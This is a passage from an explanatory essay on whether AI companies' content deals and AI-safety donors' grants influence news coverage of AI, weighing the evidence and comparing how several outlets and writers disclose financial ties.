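Coverage was heaviest in September 2026, when most of the biggest American news companies had at least one of these deals. If the deals had bought silence, coverage should have shrunk as they spread. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of Coxon's resignation even though he was accusing OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and the paper's owner had more than half of its five-year contract with OpenAI left to run. CNN and Fox News, which both take money from Meta, interviewed him the next day.

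The timing also counts against the donor theory. The extinction warnings reached the front pages in May 2023, when Tarbell was a year old and had barely begun to place reporters. The London papers that led with the story were reacting to a statement from the heads of AI companies. Donors had funded the organisation that published the statement. That funding did influence the news, but in a different way from paying journalists.

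Conflicting financial ties also make money a weaker explanation for coverage. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and receives money from Amazon, Anthropic's partner. If these ties determined its coverage, the Times would attack OpenAI and spare Anthropic, but its coverage of Coxon concerned accusations against both. Its coverage of superintelligence was mixed both before and after the lawsuit, as its profile of Eliezer Yudkowsky and its review of his book showed. The companies also provide far more money than the people who fear them do. News Corp's deal alone is worth nearly ten times everything Tarbell has ever received. OpenAI still complained to NBC, which it would not have needed to do if coverage simply followed the larger sum.

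Financial ties may still affect coverage in ways these comparisons would miss. They could affect small outlets more than large ones, or lead an editor to choose the milder of two headlines. They could also affect stories about a company's faults more than stories about the future, and the evidence from car recalls suggests checking this possibility first.

### Telling the reader

A news organisation that can't avoid a financial tie can at least disclose it. Vox (2026) promises to do so when it writes about a company that currently gives it grants or has a financial relationship with it as an investor. That promise doesn't cover a grant that ended last month, which readers might also want to know about. The AP reviews each foundation's commitment to editorial independence before it takes money. This protects the agency, but readers learn nothing from it unless the AP publishes the result.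 Donors can also encourage disclosure, as the Omidyar Network (2025) does with those it funds.

Tofel advises naming the original source of the money as well as the organisation that passed it on. In NBC's story, "The Tarbell Center supported this reporting" would have meant nothing to most readers. An adequate note, placed near the top, might have read: "The Tarbell Center pays this reporter's salary. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in this article, which has given it $150,000." Including the sum lets readers see that the tie is real but small.

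Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* is one of the most detailed policies of any outlet that covers AI. It names Tarbell as the publisher and Coefficient Giving as the main funder, and says the publication believes AI might soon transform society and could be dangerous. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not report on that company. Newton has told his audience that his partner works at Anthropic. He can cover the company on his own show, but this rule would bar him from covering it for Transformer.

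Timothy B. Lee, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes further. His *Disclosure Statement* lists every source of income he has had since 2008. Few newspaper reporters could do the same for their employer, whose contracts are often confidential. Transformer does not require reporters to disclose friendships. Many researchers, donors and journalists in the field know one another, so a friendship may influence an article more than a grant does, but no newsroom has found a practical way to list its reporters' friends.
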